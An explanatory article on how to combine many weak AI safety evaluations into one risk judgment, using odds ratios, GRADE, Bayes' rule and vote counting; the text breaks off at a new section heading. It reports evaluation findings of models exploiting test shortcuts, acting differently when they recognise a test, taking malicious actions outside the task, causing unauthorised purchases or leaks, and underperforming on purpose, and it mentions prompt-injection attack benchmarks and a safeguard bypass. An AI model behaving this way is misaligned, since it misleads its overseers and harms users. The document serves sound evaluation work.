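# Combining many weak AI safety evaluations into one justified risk judgment

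## What evaluators have to combine, and for what decision

An AI safety evaluation, or test, gives an AI model tasks or situations and scores what it does. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories run dozens of these tests on a new model before its release. The results differ in kind, size and quality, and few are conclusive on their own, yet the developer has to reach one decision from all of them. Other fields have long faced this problem. Medical statisticians pool the results of clinical trials, and safety engineers write structured arguments that a plant or an aircraft is safe enough to operate. Methods from both fields could be used for AI, but they rest on assumptions that AI tests do not always meet.

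A developer can use safety evaluations to decide whether to deploy a model, restrict it to certain users or uses, or hold it back. OpenAI deployed GPT-6 Astra with additional safeguards on 3 September 2026 and published a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, a benchmark of 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, and findings from outside testers. Anthropic had chosen restriction in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software until it had stronger protections against misuse.

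### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. OpenAI compared Astra's answers on biology with those of human experts. Astra scored 56% on 322 virology questions, above a threshold of 31% that approximates the 80th percentile of experts. It scored 41% on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the expert threshold of 54%. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four such tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological and chemical threats. Capability results matter because a model's capabilities limit the harm it can do. A model that cannot help with a weapon is safe in that respect, regardless of its inclinations or who uses it.

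A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of this kind, but usage varies. In the coding simulation, OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next turn. A monitoring model then rated each turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, meaning behaviour to which a reasonable user would strongly object, and Sol received 73. Such results are evidence about how often harm would occur without anyone seeking it.

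Safeguard tests measure whether protections such as trained refusals, filters and monitors stop someone trying to get past them. The security company Gray Swan ran the 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

A developer needs more than one of these kinds, because a good result can have several causes. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about tests run before and after safeguards are added. It says that a model may look safe only because it is not yet capable of much. Its safeguards could then be useless without anyone noticing until a more capable successor uses the same ones.

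### Why alarm and reassurance need different evidence

A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, unless the scoring was faulty, but a model that fails might succeed with different prompts, better tools or a larger budget. Evaluators rarely know when they have finished elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound.

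Evaluators also need to check a model's successes. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The asymmetry is less clear for propensity. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Astra never attacked the planted target, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI cautioned that zero attacks on two planted services did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. AISI's results support this caution. It placed Astra in a different simulation of hard hacking problems, with internet access apparently left on by accident, and saw malicious actions outside the task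 in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. But the 60 runs are not conclusive either, because Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, those runs are much weaker evidence about real use.

If a model fails in none of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found no falsified data in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained to Astra the harm that false data would do. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 150 cases per million runs, and this limit applies to real use only if the test runs resemble it. In Apollo's tests, Astra showed evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised that it was being tested,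 in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and a three-day testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

One successful attack can be enough to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's experts found a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5's protections across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they used a coding agent to build software that applied it automatically. If they had failed, OpenAI would have learned that its safeguards resisted attackers with that level of skill and that much time.

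### How a test can be weak

A weak evaluation is one whose result, on its own, should change a careful judge's view only a little. An evaluation can be weak because it has few trials. On a 60-question test, chance error alone is typically about six percentage points for a model that scores near 63%. Outside testers often cannot run more trials. According to Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get days instead of weeks, and many share one connection to the model with a cap on its use.

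Poor elicitation weakens a test in a different way, and adding questions does not fix it. Astra scored 63% on the 60 laboratory questions, below the expert threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI cautiously counted every refusal and partial answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra crossed the threshold therefore depended on how OpenAI scored refusals and partial answers.

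A score may also be only loosely related to the harm. Evaluators assess biological risk through proxies such as knowledge or planning time, rather than by carrying out an attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people. Uplift studies are of the second kind and compare how people do a task with and without the model. In one uplift study of biological attack planning that CSET describes, differences in participants' expertise were more likely than access to a language model to affect their success. A high score on a question set would not have shown this. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, says evaluators should not draw strong claims from automated tests in isolation.

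A test is saturated when models score so near the top or bottom that it can no longer separate them. A Stanford catalogue of benchmarks lists two familiar safety tests as saturated, the 100-item *SimpleSafetyTests* and the 400-item *HarmBench*. OpenAI suspects that two of the four biology tests it used to judge Astra are also saturated.

Tests can also overlap. OpenAI used the hacking problems with the planted target to test whether Astra would cheat, whether it would look for other agents to contact, and whether a monitor could catch it. These results are separate, but an oddity in that environment would affect all three.

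Finally, developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Campsie, Hall and a co-author (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that laboratories often test different things, and may use different versions, tools or settings even when they share a benchmark. Selective reporting can therefore distort a set of results even when each one is accurate.

### Measuring a difference and its chance error

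To combine results, evaluators need them on a common scale, such as an effect size, which measures how large a difference or a rate is. For failures, a convenient effect size starts from the odds, the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. In the coding simulation, Astra's odds of a serious flag were 34 to 54,184 and Sol's were 73 to 54,145. Dividing Astra's odds by Sol's gives an odds ratio of 0.47.

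Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of this ratio, the log odds ratio, which here is −0.76. Zero means no difference. Doubling the odds gives +0.69 and halving them gives −0.69, so both changes are the same distance from zero.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a log odds ratio one adds the reciprocals of the four counts and takes the square root:

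√(1/34 + 1/54,184 + 1/73 + 1/54,145) ≈ 0.21

This treats the two sets of runs as independent, which is only approximately right, since both models received the same tasks. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −1.17 to −0.36, or from 0.31 to 0.70 as an odds ratio. Nearly all of the error comes from the two small counts, which total 107 flags. The 54,218 tasks matter mainly because it took that many to produce those flags. A test with 200 runs per model and 13 or 14 failures for each would use less than a two-hundredth of the runs, yet its standard error would be about 0.40, only twice as large.

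A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty when no true difference exists. For a log odds ratio, this means an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The Astra estimate is 3.7 standard errors from zero, so it is significant. Significance depends on precision as much as on size, so a large difference may not be significant if the test is small, and even a trivial difference can be significant if the test is very large.

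Power is the probability that a test will reach significance when a real difference of a given size exists. If a new model's true odds of failure are double its predecessor's, a test with a standard error of 0.40 has a power of about 41%, so it would miss the doubling about 59% of the time.

### Updating on a result

Significance does not answer the question a decision-maker cares about most, which is how probable it is that the model is dangerous, given the result. Bayes' rule does, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

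odds of danger after the result = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 leaves the judge's opinion unchanged, and a test is weak if its ratios are close to 1.

Suppose a judge thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A test flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05 = 12 and raises the probability to 57%. A pass has a ratio of 0.40/0.95 = 0.42 and lowers it to about 4.5%. If poor elicitation means the test flags only 20% of dangerous models, a flag still raises the probability to 31%, but a pass lowers it only to 8.6%. The value of a pass therefore depends on how reliably the test flags dangerous models, which evaluators seldom know.

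Evaluators can combine several tests by multiplying their ratios, provided each ratio accounts for the results already used. If tests share a blind spot, multiplying their ratios as though the tests were independent counts the same evidence more than once.

### The eight-test example

The following data are invented. An evaluator compares a new model with its deployed predecessor on eight tests of harmful behaviour. Positive values mean the new model is worse.

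| Test | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio | Standard error of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| G | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| H | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.40 |

A standard error of 0.40 corresponds to roughly 13 or 14 failures in 200 runs for each model. Real tests would differ in precision, but using the same standard error for every test keeps the arithmetic simple.

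### Which claim, about which system

Evaluators have to say what these numbers are evidence for before averaging them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating an AI evaluation like any other scientific experiment and asking what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurements support. A usable claim about risk specifies the behaviour or harm, the system, the use and the time period.

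The system being evaluated includes the model and the tools, instructions and safeguards around it, and changing these can substantially change how two models compare. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on office tasks with many opportunities for unauthorised purchases or data leaks. Without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra caused such outcomes in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%, a log odds ratio of about −1.9. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, a log odds ratio of about −1.0. Both ratios are correct, but they describe different systems, so averaging them would give a figure that applies to neither.

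How the model will be used matters for similar reasons. OpenAI treats its coding simulation mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside users bring different tasks. Tests of the finished model can also come too late for some uses. In the Hugging Face incident, earlier OpenAI models misbehaved severely while attempting hard hacking problems. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

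The period a judgment covers matters because a product can change soon after the decision. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a system card appendix for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A judgment about a model that responds when asked may not apply to agents that run continuously.

For the eight-test example, a suitable claim would be that the new model, with its planned safeguards, will behave harmfully more often than its predecessor does in the same public use during the first six months. Because this claim is a comparison, even a firm answer would not show whether the predecessor's rate was acceptable. The claim also determines which results can be combined. A 60-question test of laboratory knowledge may matter a great deal to the release decision, but it measures knowledge, so its score does not belong in an average of how often the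 two models misbehave.

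## Judging what each test is worth before combining it

Before evaluators combine results, they need to know whether each test bears on their claim and how much they can trust its result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what a claim describes, and even a large, carefully scored test can lack it. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The claim in the eight-test example has the same form, so it is no sounder than those eight tests.

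### What a score is evidence for

In an example from Batalis, someone who cannot name the capital of Laos may still pick it from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. Multiple-choice tests of AI models likewise measure recognition, which is different evidence of knowledge from recall. Guessing also raises scores, so a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70%. Similarly, Batalis argues that a model that can find errors added to published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone work out why an experiment failed. Astra's score on questions about faulty protocols is therefore only indirect evidence of how much it could help someone in a laboratory.

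A low failure rate can mislead too. In 2023 Anthropic reported that some of its models had scored zero for bias on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One of BBQ's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were actually answering the questions, and they were not. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for grant applicants, recommends that researchers define exactly what counts as a pass and count needless refusals, like harmful answers, as failures.

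Researchers can also check construct validity with data. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) describes several such checks, including convergent validity, which is whether a test's results correlate with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity, which is whether the test can separate things that should be distinct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They ran 53 models, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the others ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning, tended to rank models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of rankings had correlations near or below zero.

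Some benchmarks seemed to measure something other than what they were labeled as measuring. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. This may be because a model that reasons badly about an ambiguous question can give the same wrong answer as a prejudiced one. A shared scoring format, such as grading by another language model, also predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

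Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests doesn't necessarily mean the tests are poor, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately. Either way, this is a problem for anyone combining results, because two tests labelled "refusal" may measure different quantities, and their average may then have no clear meaning.

### How benchmark makers handle the problem

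*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark makers deal with construct validity. Of 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these, and reviewers then selected by hand the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

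About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, since they target concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

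These figures describe academic benchmarks. The review could miss tests that companies release without peer review, as they often do in system cards. Its judgments were also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The review's eight recommendations include measuring only the target, checking for contamination (test items that have leaked into training data), and analysing the errors models make. Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores. They are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. A test's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support, and evaluators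 who change the claim have to appraise the test again.

### GRADE and its five reasons to lower confidence

A test that measures the right thing can still give an unreliable result. Medicine has a scheme for judging this, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how GRADE is used at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research.

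Reviewers rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Other studies of treatments usually start at low, because the groups may differ from the outset if patients weren't randomly allocated. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two.

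Each rating applies to one outcome, so the same trials can receive several ratings. A review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights gave a high rating to the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots. It gave a low rating to the evidence that they reduce swelling, because the trials used an unvalidated measure of swelling and the assessors knew who had worn stockings. Evaluators of AI can likewise rate a test separately for each claim it might support.

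**Risk of bias** covers flaws in design and conduct that make a result systematically wrong. In clinical trials, these include assessors knowing which treatment a patient received, heavy loss of patients during the study, and selective reporting of outcomes. OpenAI lists hazards for AI tests, most of which bias scores in a known direction. A model scores too high if it exploits a shortcut or saw the answers in training. It scores too low if it refuses, if a task is accidentally impossible, or if it underperforms on purpose. The list covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, and OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should handle propensity.

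Graders can introduce bias too. Cochrane reviewers downgraded the evidence on one kind of back surgery by two levels, partly because the surgeon had rated the results crudely and knew which patients had been operated on. A grader who knows which answers came from the new model may be biased in a similar way.

**Indirectness** is a gap between what researchers studied and what the decision is about. In medicine, trials may have enrolled healthier patients than those a doctor has to treat. In AI, researchers may have tested a different version of the system, a different use, or a proxy for the harm. Poor construct validity is also a form of indirectness. The size of the gap depends on the claim. For example, a standard harness (the prompts, tools and software around a model) suits a comparison of two models under identical conditions, but OpenAI warns that it can understate what either model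 could do with a harness built for the task.

**Imprecision** means that chance could have produced much of the result. Cochrane's guidance mentions 400 events as a rule of thumb for enough data. The eight tests in the invented example found a little over 200 failures in total, so even combined they would fall short. Reviewers treat very rare outcomes differently. None of the 2,821 passengers in the stocking trials had a blood clot in the lung, and Schünemann and colleagues say that such evidence may be rated high if the trials assessed the outcome properly. Similarly, when an AI test finds no failures, a large number of runs helps only if the grader would have recognised a failure.

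**Inconsistency** means results differ by more than chance explains, and **publication bias** means a result's likelihood of being reported depends on what it showed. Both describe a set of results, so evaluators cannot detect either from one test.

### A biology quiz and a study of novices

Suppose two tests bear on the claim that access to a model makes novices more likely to succeed at hazardous laboratory work. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice biology quiz alone. In the other, researchers randomly assign novices to attempt harmless laboratory tasks with or without the model. The table appraises typical designs of each kind.

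| Reason to lower confidence | Multiple-choice quiz | Controlled study of novices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Fixed answers leave little room for biased grading. Leaked questions and lucky guesses raise the score, and refusals lower it. | Random assignment makes the groups comparable. Participants know whether they have the model, and some may drop out. Members of the control group who secretly use another AI model shrink the difference. |
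| Indirectness | Very serious. There is no user and no laboratory work, and the model only has to recognise an answer. | Serious. The tasks are harmless substitutes, and the recruits may have less time and motivation than real attackers. |
| Imprecision | Minor. For a score of 56% on 322 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. | Often serious. With 30 people in each group and about half succeeding, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. |
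| Inconsistency | Unknown from one quiz. | Unknown from one study. |
| Publication bias | Quizzes are cheap, so a developer can run several and choose which to report. | Studies are costly and few, so a single unreported one matters more. |

A GRADE reviewer would start the novice study at high certainty and might lower it to low, taking off one level for indirectness and one for imprecision. The quiz fits none of GRADE's starting categories, since it does not compare people with and without the model. If it started at low, a reviewer would lower it to very low for indirectness. The quiz would rate much higher as evidence for the narrower claim that the model can answer questions of this kind.

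The quiz is still of some use despite its very low rating. A low score after thorough elicitation is some reassurance, because a model that cannot recognise correct answers is unlikely to be a good guide. A high score does not establish that novices would benefit, so the quiz stops being informative once models score near the maximum.

The novice study can also be misread, because its standard error is 13 points and its 95% interval therefore reaches about 25 points either side of the estimate. Even a finding of no difference would be compatible with the model raising the success rate from 50% to 75%.

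Another reviewer might downgrade the novice study by only one level. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* accepts that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently, and recommends the scheme because it makes their judgments transparent. Cochrane prefers two people to work independently and then agree on any downgrade.

### Why quality scores make poor weights

Cochrane advises its reviewers against turning such an appraisal into a number and weighting by it. Here, that would mean scoring the novice study 0.9 and the quiz 0.3, say, and multiplying each test's weight by its score. According to *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, quality scales tend to mix how well researchers reported a trial with how well they ran it, and the weights the scales give to different items are hard to justify.

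The choice of quality scale can determine whether the high-quality evidence favours a treatment, as researchers showed in 1999. They took 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, and used 25 scales to separate high-quality trials from low-quality ones. For each scale, they pooled the high-quality trials to get a relative risk, which is the risk of a clot with the newer heparin divided by the risk with the standard one. The relative risk ranged from 0.63, a clear benefit (95% interval 0.44 to 0.90), to 0.90, which was compatible with no benefit (0.67 to 1.21). Under six of the scales, the low-quality trials showed better protection from the newer drug, while the high-quality trials showed no significant advantage.

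Trials in which assessors knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average, although the interval around that figure ran from 1% to 57%. Two other flaws showed no significant association with exaggerated benefit. A summary score hides a flaw that matters among others that may not. Cochrane's *Risk of bias assessments*, a set of training slides, quotes a 1994 article by Greenland, who called quality scoring perhaps "the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". Greenland was concerned that a score can obscure why studies disagree.

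Quality weights would have a further fault even if everyone agreed on the scale. A biased test is wrong in a particular direction, and a smaller weight dilutes the error without removing it. Tests D and H in the eight-test example have log odds ratios of 0.4 and 1.6, which average 1.0. Suppose a grading error has inflated H by 1.0, so that the average should be 0.5. Giving H half the weight of D produces

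(0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6) / 1.5 = 0.8

which is still much too high. Now suppose instead that the grader missed some of the new model's failures and H should have been 2.0. The correct average is then 1.2, and the same weights move the answer from 1.0 to 0.8, further from the truth. Multiplying the result itself is worse still. It turns H's 1.6 into 0.8, as though a badly run test were evidence that the two models behave alike.

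### Excluding, comparing and correcting

*Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias*, a survey, found that only 28 groups (56%) gave specific advice on how to use quality appraisals in an analysis. The most common suggestions were to set a threshold for inclusion, to run a sensitivity analysis and to analyse subgroups of studies separately.

A threshold removes tests that break a stated rule. *Core GRADE 4*, part of a guide to GRADE, has users first classify each study as being at low or high risk of bias. Schünemann and colleagues recommend limiting the main analysis, where possible, to studies at low risk, or at low and unclear risk. For AI tests, a rule could set limits on refusals or leaked questions. Desai and colleagues dropped any benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best and median models was below 0.05.

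Evaluators need to set these rules before they see the results. The plain average of the eight invented log odds ratios is 0.45, an odds ratio of 1.57. If an evaluator looked for faults in tests G and H because their results were alarming, and then dropped both tests, the average would fall to 0.15, an odds ratio of 1.16. The faults might be real, but tests A and B, which favour the new model, might have the same faults, and nobody would have checked.

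In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator calculates the result with and without the doubtful tests. If G and H failed a rule set in advance, the evaluator could publish both averages, and readers would see how much of the apparent difference came from those two tests. This is most useful when both results lead to the same decision, because otherwise the evaluator still has to judge how bad the doubtful tests are.

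Sometimes evaluators know enough about a bias to correct for it. Say a test gives an estimate *y* with standard error *s*, and they judge that bias has shifted it by about *b*, with a standard error of *u* for that judgment. If the two errors are independent, the corrected figures are:

corrected estimate = *y* − *b*

corrected standard error = √(*s*² + *u*²)

Suppose the evaluator regrades a sample of test H by hand and concludes that the automatic grader inflated the log odds ratio by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.4. H's estimate falls from 1.6 to 1.1, and its standard error rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Its 95% interval was 0.8 to 2.4 and is now about 0 to 2.2. In an average that weights tests by their precision, H's weight would halve. A quality score of 0.5 would also halve the weight, but it would leave the estimate at 1.6. The correction's assumptions are also explicit, so a critic who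 thinks the bias was 0.2 can redo the calculation.

Published evaluations already contain some of the numbers needed to judge a test's worth. The difference between METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 before and after human review shows the size of one bias. Astra's scores on the laboratory questions under OpenAI's two ways of scoring refusals give the ends of a plausible range.

### If every test has a flaw

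Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper they reviewed, so an evaluator who excluded every flawed test might have none left to combine. The developer would still have to decide what to do with the model, but with less evidence.

A weak test can still provide useful evidence if evaluators state which way it is likely to err. If a model refuses many questions in a capability test and still exceeds the expert threshold, refusals cannot explain the high score, so it remains a cause for concern. A low score on the same test would be weak evidence of low capability, because refusals could explain it. GRADE formally applies this reasoning, mainly to non-randomised studies. Reviewers can raise a rating when all the plausible biases would have reduced the effect that the studies found. Similarly, in the study of novices, if some of the control group secretly used other AI models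 and the group with the tested model still did clearly better, the model's true benefit is probably larger than the study's estimate.

The evaluator does not need an exact figure. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, poor elicitation cut the likelihood ratio of a flag from 12 to 4. An evaluator who cannot tell how good the elicitation was still knows that a flag at least quadruples the odds of danger, and that a pass may be very weak evidence of safety.

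This reply is much weaker when nobody knows the direction of the bias, as can happen with evaluation awareness. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. In such a case, an evaluator can set *b* to zero and choose a *u* large enough to cover the plausible effects. A *u* of 1.0 would raise a test's standard error from 0.40 to 1.08 and leave the test with about a seventh of its original weight in a precision-weighted average. That adjustment is enough only if the unknown bias varies independently from test to test, because averaging will not remove an error that all the tests share.

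## Counting how many tests a model passes or fails

Once evaluators have decided which tests to keep, the simplest way to combine them is to count how many the model passed. Statisticians call this vote counting, because each test gets one vote regardless of how precise it was or how large a difference it found. People often do it without noticing. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2019) warn that phrases such as "most studies found" are informal vote counts, and that readers often cannot tell what rule the writer used. The statement that Astra exceeded the expert threshold on three of four biology tests is also a vote count.

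### Three rules applied to the same eight tests

An evaluator could count the tests on which the new model was significantly worse, and raise an alarm if they form a majority. In the eight-test example, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 × 0.40 = 0.78 from zero. Only tests G (1.1) and H (1.6) exceed this in the harmful direction, so the count is 2 of 8, which looks reassuring. Becker (2007), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, describes another common version, in which reviewers sort results into significantly for, significantly against and not significant, and the largest group determines the conclusion. Here the largest group is "not significant", with six tests. That group includes both test F, where the new model's odds of failure were double its predecessor's, and test A, where they were little more than half its predecessor's.

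Alternatively, the evaluator could ignore whether each difference is significant and count the tests on which the new model did worse. It did worse on six of the eight, C to H. A sign test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if the new model were equally likely to do better or worse on each test. The probability of six or more out of eight is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 14%. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.29, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only eight tests, the sign test can reach significance only if all eight differences are in the same direction, since a split of seven to one has a p-value of 0.07.

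Under an any-failure rule, the developer holds the release if the new model is significantly worse on even one test. Either G or H would be enough, so the developer holds it.

The table shows how often each rule would raise an alarm about the new model, assuming the eight tests are independent. In the last column, the true log odds ratio on every test is 0.45 (57% higher odds of failure), the average of the eight results.

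| Rule for raising an alarm | Result in the example | Chance of an alarm if the models are equally safe | Chance of an alarm if the new model's odds of failure are 57% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tests significantly worse | 2 of 8, no alarm | Practically zero | 1% |
| Significant sign test | 6 of 8, no alarm | 0.4% | 33% |
| Any test significantly worse | G and H, alarm | 18% | 83% |

A majority of significant results is so rare that its absence means very little. The two significant results are a bad sign. If the models were equally safe, two or more of the eight tests would show the new model significantly worse only 1.6% of the time. If the new model had 57% higher odds of failure, this would happen about half the time. Reporting that "six of eight tests found no significant difference" is therefore misleading, because it makes evidence of a problem sound reassuring.

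### Why adding tests can make a count worse

If the true log odds ratio is 0.45 in every test, each test has a power of only about 20%, meaning it would detect the difference about 20% of the time. A majority of eight independent tests would be significant about 1% of the time, and a majority of twenty about 0.06% of the time. The majority rule therefore becomes almost useless for detecting the difference as the evaluator collects more evidence.

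Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1980 that this is a general problem. As Song and Tseng (2014) explain in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, the share of studies that reach significance approaches the power of a single study as studies accumulate. If that power is below the share the rule requires, the chance of detecting a real effect falls towards zero. For tests with a standard error of 0.40, power reaches 50% only when the new model's odds of failure are about 2.2 times its predecessor's. To reach 50% power for a log odds ratio of 0.45, each test would need about three times as many runs.

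The same arithmetic appears in the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. A test with 20% power misses a real danger 80% of the time, so a majority vote of such tests nearly always misses it.

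Counting how many tests point in each direction works better for the same reason. If the true log odds ratio is 0.45, each test has an 87% chance of pointing the right way, and a majority of eight tests would do so 99% of the time. But if the models are equally safe, each test is equally likely to point either way, and five or more of the eight would show the new model as worse 36% of the time. The sign test guards against such false alarms, but it would detect a true difference of this size only 33% of the time. All these figures assume that the tests are independent, which they aren't if they share a blind spot.

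Song and Tseng measured how much vote counting misses. They simulated ten studies of 10,000 genes and looked for genes whose activity differed between two groups of people in at least six studies. About 500 genes met this criterion. Vote counting found 234, nearly all of them correct, so it missed more than half. Their proposed alternative selected 620 genes. About 18% of these differed in fewer than six studies, but the rest included nearly all the genes they were looking for.

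In this method, the evaluator chooses a number of tests in advance and then finds the smallest p-value threshold that this many results meet. Suppose the evaluator in the eight-test example had chosen five. Test D has the fifth-smallest one-sided p-value, 0.16, where one-sided means that only chance results in the harmful direction are counted. If the models were equally safe, five or more of eight independent tests would have p-values this low only 0.4% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a reader would expect from "2 of 8". The new model may not be worse on all five tests, though, because the calculation only compares the results with what would happen if it were worse on none.

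Vote counting can also exaggerate an effect. The teaching text *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example in which two small studies, with 50 participants in total, find significant effects, and a third study, with 550 participants, finds an effect close to zero. The count favours an effect by two to one, although more than 90% of the participants were in the study that found almost nothing. Two brief attempts to provoke bad behaviour from an AI model could outvote a large automated test in the same way.

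### What a count of directions leaves out

Counting directions also ignores the size of each difference. Test H would count once against the new model whether its log odds ratio was 1.6 or 0.1.

Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, argues that the sign test can point in the wrong direction when true effects differ between studies. The test assumes that every study has the same chance of a positive result. This holds if no study has a real effect, because each chance is then one half, but generally not if the effects differ. In one of the article's scenarios, seven of twelve studies have slight positive effects, each with a 55% chance of producing a positive estimate. The other five have strong negative effects, each with a 5% chance. Most of the true effects are positive, yet the sign test would find a significant negative result 12.6% of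 the time and a significant positive one less than 0.1% of the time.

Nikolakopoulos accepts that these scenarios are extreme. An evaluator who thinks five strong negative effects should outweigh seven slight positive ones cares about the size of the effects, and so should measure it where possible. In the eight-test example, a test of the average log odds ratio would detect the assumed 57% increase about 89% of the time, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm about the new model.

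### False alarms when any failure stops a release

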